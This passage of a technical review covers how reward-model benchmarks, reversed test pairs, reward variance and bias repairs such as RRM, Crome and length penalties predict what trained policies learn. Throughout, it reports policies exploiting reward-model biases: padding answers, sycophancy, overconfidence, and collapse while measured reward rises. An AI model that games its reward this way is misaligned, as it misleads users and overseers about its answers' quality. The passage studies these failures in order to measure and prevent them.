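Both benchmarks easily separate the three bad reward models from the other 14. Among those 14, scores on both benchmarks still predict best-of-N results, but higher scores go with worse PPO results. These negative correlations arise mostly because the top-scoring reward models came from a different model family than the policy, so they don't show that accuracy harms training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a team should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to its own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

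The RM-Bench paper reports a positive correlation between its scores and the performance of trained policies. The overall scores in the table mix aligned, matched and reversed pairs, so they don't show how well hard accuracy alone predicts that performance. In the 2024 RM-Bench results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score but got only a third of the hard chat pairs right. It was also one of the nine reward models in the human-vote study, where the policy trained with it scored 1176, two points below the starting model. Its low hard score would have predicted this result better than its overall score, but one example isn't enough to establish a pattern.

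### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. It compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge responses. A judgement counts as spuriously correct if the choice is right but the reasons don't match a reference explanation.

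| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 choices that were spuriously correct | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Effect on a Qwen3-8B policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so a team that watched only the reward would have missed the collapse.

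The paper illustrates spurious correctness with a user who froze during a presentation. The better answer is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, and the judge picks it because of the list. This pair is aligned for formatting. In a reversed pair, the sympathetic answer would be plain prose and the worse, clinical answer would have the bullets, so a judge that relied on lists would choose wrongly. Reversed pairs can therefore be used to test for the same fault in reward models that return only a number, without reasons.

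Across the judges in the study, the trained policy's average performance correlated with accuracy at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. It correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the fidelity score, the share of judgements with both the right choice and matching reasons. These figures come from very few judges, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. The paper's main table of policy results leaves out RRM-32B. Among the six judges in that table, fidelity still predicts performance better than accuracy does, but by much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.81.

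Lai and colleagues had also trained two of those six judges to give matching reasons, and these two produced the best policy at each model size. This is useful evidence for the training method, but weaker evidence that fidelity would predict the results of judges trained by other means, because the extra training could have improved these two in other ways too. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, although the researchers compared its checks with human ones.

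### Does fixing a reversed score change the policy?

For reWordBench, Wu and colleagues made a reward model more robust by training it to give paraphrases similar scores, then tested its effect on a policy's answers. Answers obtained with it won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with an ordinarily trained reward model. Since 50% would mean no difference, even the best result was a modest gain. The comparisons measured overall quality, and paraphrases don't usually reverse a confounder, so the experiment doesn't show that improving a reward model's score on reversed pairs would reduce the matching bias in a policy's answers.

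BiasReducer comes closer to testing that. Its method relies on the final step of a typical reward model, which multiplies an internal representation h of the response by a list of weights w:

r = w · h + b

Liu and colleagues change only w. They first train a sparse autoencoder so that chosen parts of its output track seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They use natural differences between responses to determine which part should track each attribute, and for most attributes they use rewritten responses to determine which direction means more of it. Another part captures the changes that rewriting always causes, to keep them separate from the attributes.

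They next calculate C, the direction in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and remove some of the weights' dependence on it:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

Suppose a reward model has weights of 3 on length and 4 on correctness, and C points purely along length. The new weights are 0 and 4 with λ = 1, or 1.5 and 4 with λ = 0.5. In real models, C also overlaps with directions that matter for quality, so the researchers choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set limit.

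For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top edits, usually up to four. It has access to the responses in the new dataset but not the labels.

The policy experiments used RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 20.3% on Arena-StyleConflict before editing and 56.1% afterwards. Two small policies were trained with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10 and scored needless verbosity and sycophancy.

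| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

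Both policies became wordier when trained against the original reward model. On Qwen3-4B, this training added 57 words and hardly changed quality, while training against the edited reward model added only 11 words and led to better answers. Best-of-N selection with up to 256 candidates also produced less verbose answers after the edit.

The test score predicted the direction of the bias but not its size. The same reward model, with the same score of 20.3%, lengthened one policy's answers by 21% and the other's by 6%. The two reversed tests also gave different results for the edited reward model, which scored 56.1% on Arena-StyleConflict but only 34.0% on the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench. From the RM-Bench score, one would have expected a strong preference for elaborate answers to remain, but Qwen3-4B's answers grew by only 4% and Llama's became shorter.

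Comparing two versions of one reward model can't show how well a test predicts bias in general. The edits may also have covered several attributes at once, so a weaker preference for length may not be the only cause of the change in word count. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which scored 50.7% on Arena-StyleConflict before editing, would have been a useful comparison. If the test is predictive, training against that model should add fewer words than training against the original RM-Mistral-7B.

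### The size of score differences

Pairwise accuracy measures which response scores higher, but not by how much. Only the order matters in best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning the size of the difference affects how fast the policy changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt:

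Var = E[(r(x, y) − mean score for x)²]

Suppose two reward models rank three equally likely answers correctly. One scores them 0, 1 and 2, and the other scores them 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the second model's scores is 10,000 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. This minimum would be about 20 times longer for the second model. Razin and colleagues compare reward models on a common scale, because otherwise multiplying every score by ten would appear to fix the slow training.

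They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against each of six reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the six differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses, and the rest of their data came from the UltraFeedback dataset. The sixth was the true reward with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order.

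| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94.

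The negative correlations partly reflect the experiment's design, because there were only six reward models, one was built to be accurate and slow, and accuracy on UltraFeedback mostly rose as variance fell. High variance also doesn't make a reward model safe. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance increased that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

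Razin and colleagues help to explain why benchmarks predict best-of-N performance better than PPO performance. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. They also show that a reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well but another's badly, so no single ranking of reward models can suit every policy.

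Reversed accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a reward model favours length. Two reward models could both get 40% of length-reversed pairs right, even if one adds a little to the score of a long answer and the other adds a great deal. A developer can measure the difference in score using pairs of rewritten answers that differ only in length. They should then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the scores for the starting policy's own answers to the same prompt. If length adds 0.4 points and those scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the policy can easily beat its usual answers by adding words. If the standard deviation is 4, length will have little influence at first.

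### Errors that do little harm

An ordinary accuracy score counts every wrong choice equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that in a simplified form of reinforcement learning, some errors barely matter and others speed up learning. Each possible response y has a logit, a number that sets its probability π(y). If the responses share no features, the logit changes at the rate

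π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average reward. A response becomes more likely only if it scores above the average, and common responses change faster than rare ones.

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a true reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a true reward of −1. The average true reward is −0.62.

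| | Reward | Probability | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre response, scored correctly | 0.8 | 20% | 0.284 |
| Best response | 1 | 1% | 0.016 |

The mediocre response gains probability about 17 times faster than the best one, so the policy drifts towards it and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre response becomes less likely (−0.004) and the best one becomes more likely (0.020). Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They saw a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following either one could lead the policy to learn only the easier one.

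They prove that two other kinds of error usually do little harm:

- **Errors on responses that score below the policy's average.** Training makes these responses less likely anyway, unless they closely resemble high-scoring ones.
- **Errors on responses the policy rarely produces.** If all the wrongly scored responses together are rare enough at the start, the policy will stay close to the one that the true reward would have produced.

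The theorem about rare responses offers limited reassurance about confounders. The starting probability it permits shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so it covers a long run only if the errors are extremely rare at the start. Length bias affects a large share of ordinary responses. The theorem fits an oddity such as triple spacing much better, at least in a short run.

Harm-aware accuracy, derived from this analysis, counts a wrong choice as an error only if the worse response also scores at or above the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 1.5 and a reward model gives a correct, concise answer 1.0. If it gives a padded wrong answer 1.2, only ordinary accuracy counts an error. If it gives the padded answer 2.0, both measures do. A developer has to sample some responses from the starting policy to calculate the average.

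The comparison of the two measures used 13 reward models and four small policies, with three training runs for each combination and ArmoRM again as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually ranked the reward models better, and choosing the model that scored highest on it usually lost less true reward. But the rank correlations with the gain in true reward were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to pairs with improbable responses did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should.

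A team could apply the same adjustment to reversed pairs, but it should also report ordinary reversed accuracy, because a reward model's errors tend to recur across pairs. A preference for padding between two low-scoring answers may also appear between two high-scoring ones, so a low-scoring pair can reveal a dangerous bias even if its own two responses would never affect training.

### A study that would test the prediction directly

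None of these studies relates scores on reversed pairs to the matching bias in trained policies across many reward models. For length, such a study could run as follows:

1. Collect at least 30 reward models that vary in their preference for length. Some could be public models, and others could be the deliberately biased ones used to check the test.
2. Record each model's accuracy on aligned, matched and reversed pairs, along with its reward variance for each starting policy. Publish the predictions before any policy training begins.
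3. Train at least two different policies against each reward model, with several random seeds, and save copies at fixed KL divergences from the starting policy. Otherwise a policy could look less biased simply because it had changed less.
4. Measure how much longer the answers become, and ask people who don't know which reward model was used whether the extra text is useful.
5. Check whether reversed accuracy predicts needless length better than ordinary accuracy, the family of the underlying language model or reward variance does.

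The study should also include a second bias, such as flattery. If scores on length-reversed pairs predict growth in flattery just as well as growth in length, the test probably measures the reward model's general quality.

The number of reward models matters more than the number of test pairs or training runs. If the observed correlation between reversed accuracy and needless length were 0.6, these would be the approximate 95% intervals:

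| Reward models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With 30 reward models, two policies and three seeds, the study would need 180 training runs. Shang and colleagues have already completed 156 with policies of one to three billion parameters, so the study is feasible with policies of that size. If they kept the trained policies, someone could score their 13 reward models on a reversed test and measure how the policies' answers changed in length, although the predictions would then be made after training.

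Researchers could check, without training any models, whether scores on a length-reversed test predict how strongly reward models select for length in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues have 113 reward models' choices among the same sets of 16 answers. Comparing the length of each chosen answer with the average for its set would show how strongly each reward model selects for length. Researchers could then compare these results with the same reward models' scores on the length-reversed test.

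## Failures that a fixed test set cannot show

Teams run reversed tests to find failures they can fix. If a reward model fails on length or jargon and then passes after the team retrains or edits it, that pass is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that nobody had repaired. The model may have learned to recognise the kind of pair in the test, or the repair may push a policy towards some other unwanted feature.

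### Repairs that raise test scores

After measuring the biases of four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove them by counterfactual fine-tuning. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, while the chosen response stayed labeled as the better one. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

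Miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. RewardBench scores barely changed. The size of the improvement varied widely, and two features got worse:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, since the original models already chose such responses no more often than people did. Every new training pair was a reversed pair, so a model could lower its loss by giving a lower score to any response with the feature.

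*RRM* needs no list of features. For each training pair, it borrows the responses from two other pairs chosen at random, which gives six responses to compare under the original prompt. A response written for that prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. Each original pair yields 14 new comparisons, six of them ties. Borrowed responses are as likely to be long or heavily formatted as the ones they lose to, so neither feature predicts the winner. Training on these comparisons raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with this reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat answers, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

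*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds edits that change quality. In its method, Crome, a language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. If m is the margin between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

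−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

Crome's loss on a pair labeled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. Before training, Crome discards the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

The paper compares the three kinds of training on RewardBench, using Gemma-2-9B as the underlying language model:

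| Training | Model that compares two responses together | Model that scores each response separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

When the model scores responses separately, Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety questions, where Crome scored 84.1% and RRM 73.1%. On Chat-Hard, the section of harder chat pairs, Crome scored 65.8% and RRM 69.2%. The average is therefore a poor measure of how well Crome handles misleading style in conversation.

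A length bias can also survive training on pairs with borrowed or unrelated answers. A reward model could learn to reward length only in answers that fit the question. It would then score a relevant answer above a borrowed one and score two borrowed answers equally, as the training requires. But it would still give the longer of two relevant answers a higher score.

### When the test resembles the repair

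GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. People labelled the test pairs, so the fall in miscalibration is a real improvement on those pairs. It is less certain that the models also improved at judging jargon from other sources, including a policy being trained.

Suppose GPT-4o puts "it is important to note" in 90% of the answers it pads, and a repaired reward model has learned to penalise that phrase. The reward model gets every pair with the phrase right, but only 35% of other length-reversed pairs. It would score 93.5% on a test that GPT-4o wrote, but only about 38% on pairs from a policy that uses the phrase in 5% of its padded answers.

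A team can reduce this problem by building the test differently from the repair data. For example, it could repair the model with rewritten pairs and test it on relabelled human votes or hand-edited answers. Crome's results on reWordBench are useful because Crome never trained on that benchmark's changes. It did better than the other two kinds of training on 21 of the 23 changes, though few of those changes reverse a confounder.

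Even an independent test covers only the features that its builders chose, in responses that they collected beforehand.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues study what they call reward bias substitution, in which a repair aimed at one feature leads the policy to exploit another. To detect it, they compare a policy trained against the original reward model with one trained against the repaired model. They ask whether true reward changed, and whether any irrelevant feature changed other than the one the repair targeted. The main outcomes are:

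- **Success:** true reward rises and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- **Substitution:** another irrelevant feature changes, and true reward stays the same or falls.
- **Overcorrection:** true reward falls, but no other irrelevant feature changes.
- **No effect:** neither changes.

In a contaminated success, true reward rises but another irrelevant feature changes too. A team could easily mistake this for a full success because the policy has improved overall.

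To see how substitution happens, consider the best possible policy under a KL penalty with weight λ:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Training reweights the answers of the starting policy, π₀, in favour of those with high rewards. Rewarding one feature therefore also increases features that tend to occur with it in π₀'s answers, and reduces features that tend to occur apart from it.

Let L be an answer's length and C its expressed confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Suppose that both are normally distributed with correlation ρ and that the reward is a·L + b·C. After training, the averages are

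length = (a + ρb)/λ, confidence = (b + ρa)/λ

Hedges add words, so longer answers may be less confident. If ρ = −0.5 and a, b and λ all equal 1, a perfect repair for length sets a to zero and leaves b at 1.

| Policy | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0 |
| Trained against the original reward model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained against the repaired reward model | −0.5 | 1.0 |

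The repair doubles the increase in confidence, although the reward for confidence has not changed. The reward for length favoured long, hedged answers, which partly offset the reward for confidence. By removing the reward for length, the repair also removes this offset.

Whether the repair raises or lowers average confidence depends on the starting policy. If ρ were +0.5, the same repair would lower it from 1.5 to 1.0. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an irrelevant feature as substitution, including a decrease, so the term also covers some changes that a team might welcome.

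### Why the test data cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even given the true reward for every test response.

Their proof adds a third feature, quality Q, which is the true reward. The original reward model scores L + C + Q, and the repaired one scores C + Q. In the test data, the three features are uncorrelated. The proof then keeps the test data and both reward models fixed and changes only the starting policy. The table gives a version of their four cases with λ = 1:

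| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5 in the middle two rows, so confidence falls there instead of rising, but the argument is the same. Every test set score is the same in all four cases because the test responses and their rewards are the same. The outcomes differ because the starting policy's answers have different correlations, which the test set contains no information about.

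The proof therefore requires test responses from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If a team samples the test responses from that policy and knows λ, it can estimate the outcome by weighting each response in proportion to exp(r/λ). This works badly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the estimate then depends on only a few samples.

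The data used to design a repair can also affect whether it helps. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward falls with length among short answers and rises with length among longer ones. The estimated effect of length is −1.4 in a dataset of short answers and +1.0 in a dataset of average-length answers. Subtracting the first estimate raises true reward, while subtracting the second lowers it. Two teams using different datasets could therefore correct the same reward model for length bias and get opposite results.

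A companion theorem shows that a team can always identify the outcome if it has answers from the policies trained before and after the repair, the true reward, and a complete list of irrelevant features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are changes in the averages of the true reward and the irrelevant features.

The assumptions are hard to meet. A team that knew the true reward of every answer would not need a reward model, so in practice it has to rely on answer keys or human judges. A feature missing from the list can change without anyone noticing. Averages can also hide a change, for instance if a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and hesitant on easy ones. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result can show only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

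Reversed tests are still informative despite the impossibility theorem, which proves that misleading cases exist but not that they are common. The theorem concerns whether a repair worked, but a reward model that prefers padded wrong answers is faulty regardless of the starting policy.

Reversed tests can also help a team anticipate substitution. In the example above, a confidence-reversed test could reveal the reward for confidence before anyone repaired the length bias. If confidence had not affected the reward (b = 0), the same repair would have raised average confidence from −0.5 to 0, the starting policy's average. Testing several correlated features therefore gives a team a better idea of how a policy might change after a repair, though the team still has to check the policy's answers.

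### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also produced substitution in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork-V2 reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
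| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model picks from listed options, did not change. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

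Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, though it is less clear how. A policy that loses 15 points of accuracy should become less confident, but this one became slightly more confident, which fits the idea that it dropped its hedges to shorten its answers. However, shorter answers also leave less room to recall facts or work through a question, which could lower accuracy even if the penalty did not encourage confidence.

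The penalty may also have created a new bias towards brevity, since this reward model may not have favoured length to begin with. Fein and colleagues found that a Skywork-V2 model of the same size and family already gave lower scores to padded maths answers.

The length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in this experiment, although a separate analysis suggested that it might. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, they found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. The lack of a clear effect on sycophancy suggests that a correlation between two features in other models' answers is not enough to predict substitution.

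### Published corrections under best-of-N selection

The same researchers re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction. The other, by Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the model's internal representation that tracks length and removes its contribution to the score.

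By the usual measure, the curve worked very well. On the prompts of AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. However, this figure pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Prompt | Answer length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 2.0 |
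| A | 200 words | 1.0 |
| B | 300 words | 2.5 |
| B | 400 words | 1.5 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is zero. But the shorter answer scores one point higher on both prompts, so selecting by reward would always pick the shorter answer.

Something similar happened with the real models. Within AlpacaEval prompts, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K maths problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before.

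The effects on quality were mixed. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, the accuracy of the selected GSM8K answers dropped by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' correction did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models. These results are evidence against relying on the pooled correlation, but not against correcting length bias in general.

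Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers that propose or test ways to reduce bias in preference learning:

| Evidence about the resulting policy or selected answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the paper did not report the untargeted features needed to rule out substitution | 12 |
| No measurement of true reward | 13 |

Two of the five papers in the first row are there because of the new tests, including one by Fein, Lamparth and others. None of the 30 papers reports enough to establish a full success, and none measures confidence in the policy's answers. This means nobody looked for substitution in a way that could rule it out, not that the corrections caused it.

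Comparisons of overall quality leave the same gap. When Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's pick 21.9% of the time, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that Crome selects better answers by GPT-4's standard, but the win rate alone cannot show whether those answers were also more confident or more flattering.

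### Testing a repair on a policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running a repaired reward model in best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They advise measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum, together with the change in true reward. A team could put this into practice as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from both starting policies, one of which should be the policy the team plans to train. Include plenty of prompts with checkable answers.
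2. Have the original and the repaired reward model each pick the best answer. Both choose from the same 16, so any difference between their picks comes from the repair.
3. Compare the picks for correctness and for every feature on the team's list, especially those the repair did not target. Use answer keys, people or a judge that does not share the reward model's instructions.
4. If the team plans to use reinforcement learning, repeat the comparison with two short training runs, one against each reward model, because training can make rare habits common.
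5. Turn the bad picks into new reversed pairs.

For the last step, suppose the repaired model picks a short, confident, wrong answer over a longer, hedged, correct one. This pair reverses the training correlation for confidence but keeps the one for length, so a set of length-reversed pairs would never include it. The original length-biased model might have judged it correctly. Once someone has confirmed the labels, the team can use some of the new pairs for the next repair and keep others, from different prompts, for testing.

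The comparison needs enough questions to detect a harmful change. If exactly one of the two models' picks is correct on 15% of 1,000 questions, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 2.4 points. A set of that size is large enough to detect a loss like the one on TriviaQA, but not a loss of one point.

If true reward falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of the correction, for example a quarter, a half and three quarters. If any partially corrected model gives better answers than the uncorrected one, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and no weaker version of the correction will help.

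It is also useful to report the spread of the reward scores before and after a repair, because pairwise accuracy does not change when all the scores shrink by the same factor. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. The policy then moves less from its starting point, and a team could mistake this for the removal of a bias. Rescaling the repaired model's scores to their original spread before a short training run avoids this mistake.
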